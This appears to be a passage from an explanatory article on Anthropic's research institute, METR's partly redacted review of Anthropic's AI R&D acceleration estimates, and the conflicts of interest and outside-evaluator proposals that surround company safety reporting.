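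Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It left the main conclusions in place but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

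The reason makes sense, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is teaching competitors how to do it. But the information is also commercially valuable, and a company interested only in profit would probably have removed much of it too, so readers cannot separate the two motives. They at least know that evidence is missing, which they would not know about an internal study that Anthropic never released.

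Secrecy about research methods is a weaker explanation for the wording of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what METR revealed about the private one. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

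Anthropic's public statement that the acceleration was "less than two" matched its best guess but left out how uncertain that guess was. Admitting the uncertainty would not have taught a competitor how to train a model. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models available in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

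In May, METR (2026) also wrote that an earlier risk report, the February edition, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. The February edition relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

Both risk reports are company documents, so they do not show that the Institute withheld anything. The Institute had promised to tell the public how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and it published more than before. But METR produced the best public estimate, and the strongest evidence for that estimate remains secret.

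Some of Anthropic's later disclosures came from outside the Institute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) charted Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that labs rarely share such data. A competitor's example, rather than the Institute's agenda, prompted the release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's figures in November and had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure.

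### Research inside a developer

To defend the Institute, Anthropic argues, as it long has for safety research, that good work requires close contact with the most capable models. METR's assessment supports this. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump with Mythos, but the internal models made that much harder to believe.

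The argument shows that researchers need access, but they do not have to be employees. METR's staff were not Anthropic employees, and they still received what METR called unprecedented access. Anthropic has also admitted a weakness of its own research, writing in its description of the outside-researcher pilot that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" instead of those that outside researchers would ask.

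Axios called the Institute partly "a positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility. Clark replied that the aim had always been to "tell the whole story", both the risks and the benefits. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for letting METR in and would have accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get a report at all. But he also wanted Congress to see the full version, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

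Other critics no longer give the company the benefit of the doubt. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was trying to show it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

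The conflict of interest is greatest in the Institute's newest area, recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that this is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The Institute therefore has to study the dangers of something its employer believes it needs. A finding that Anthropic should stop pursuing it would hurt the company's business far more than anything the three teams have published so far.

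Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators could help. People from several independent organisations would work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as those the Institute published in September. If Anthropic also lets them publish without removing their most important evidence, they will have the access that justifies the Institute without working for the company they are judging.
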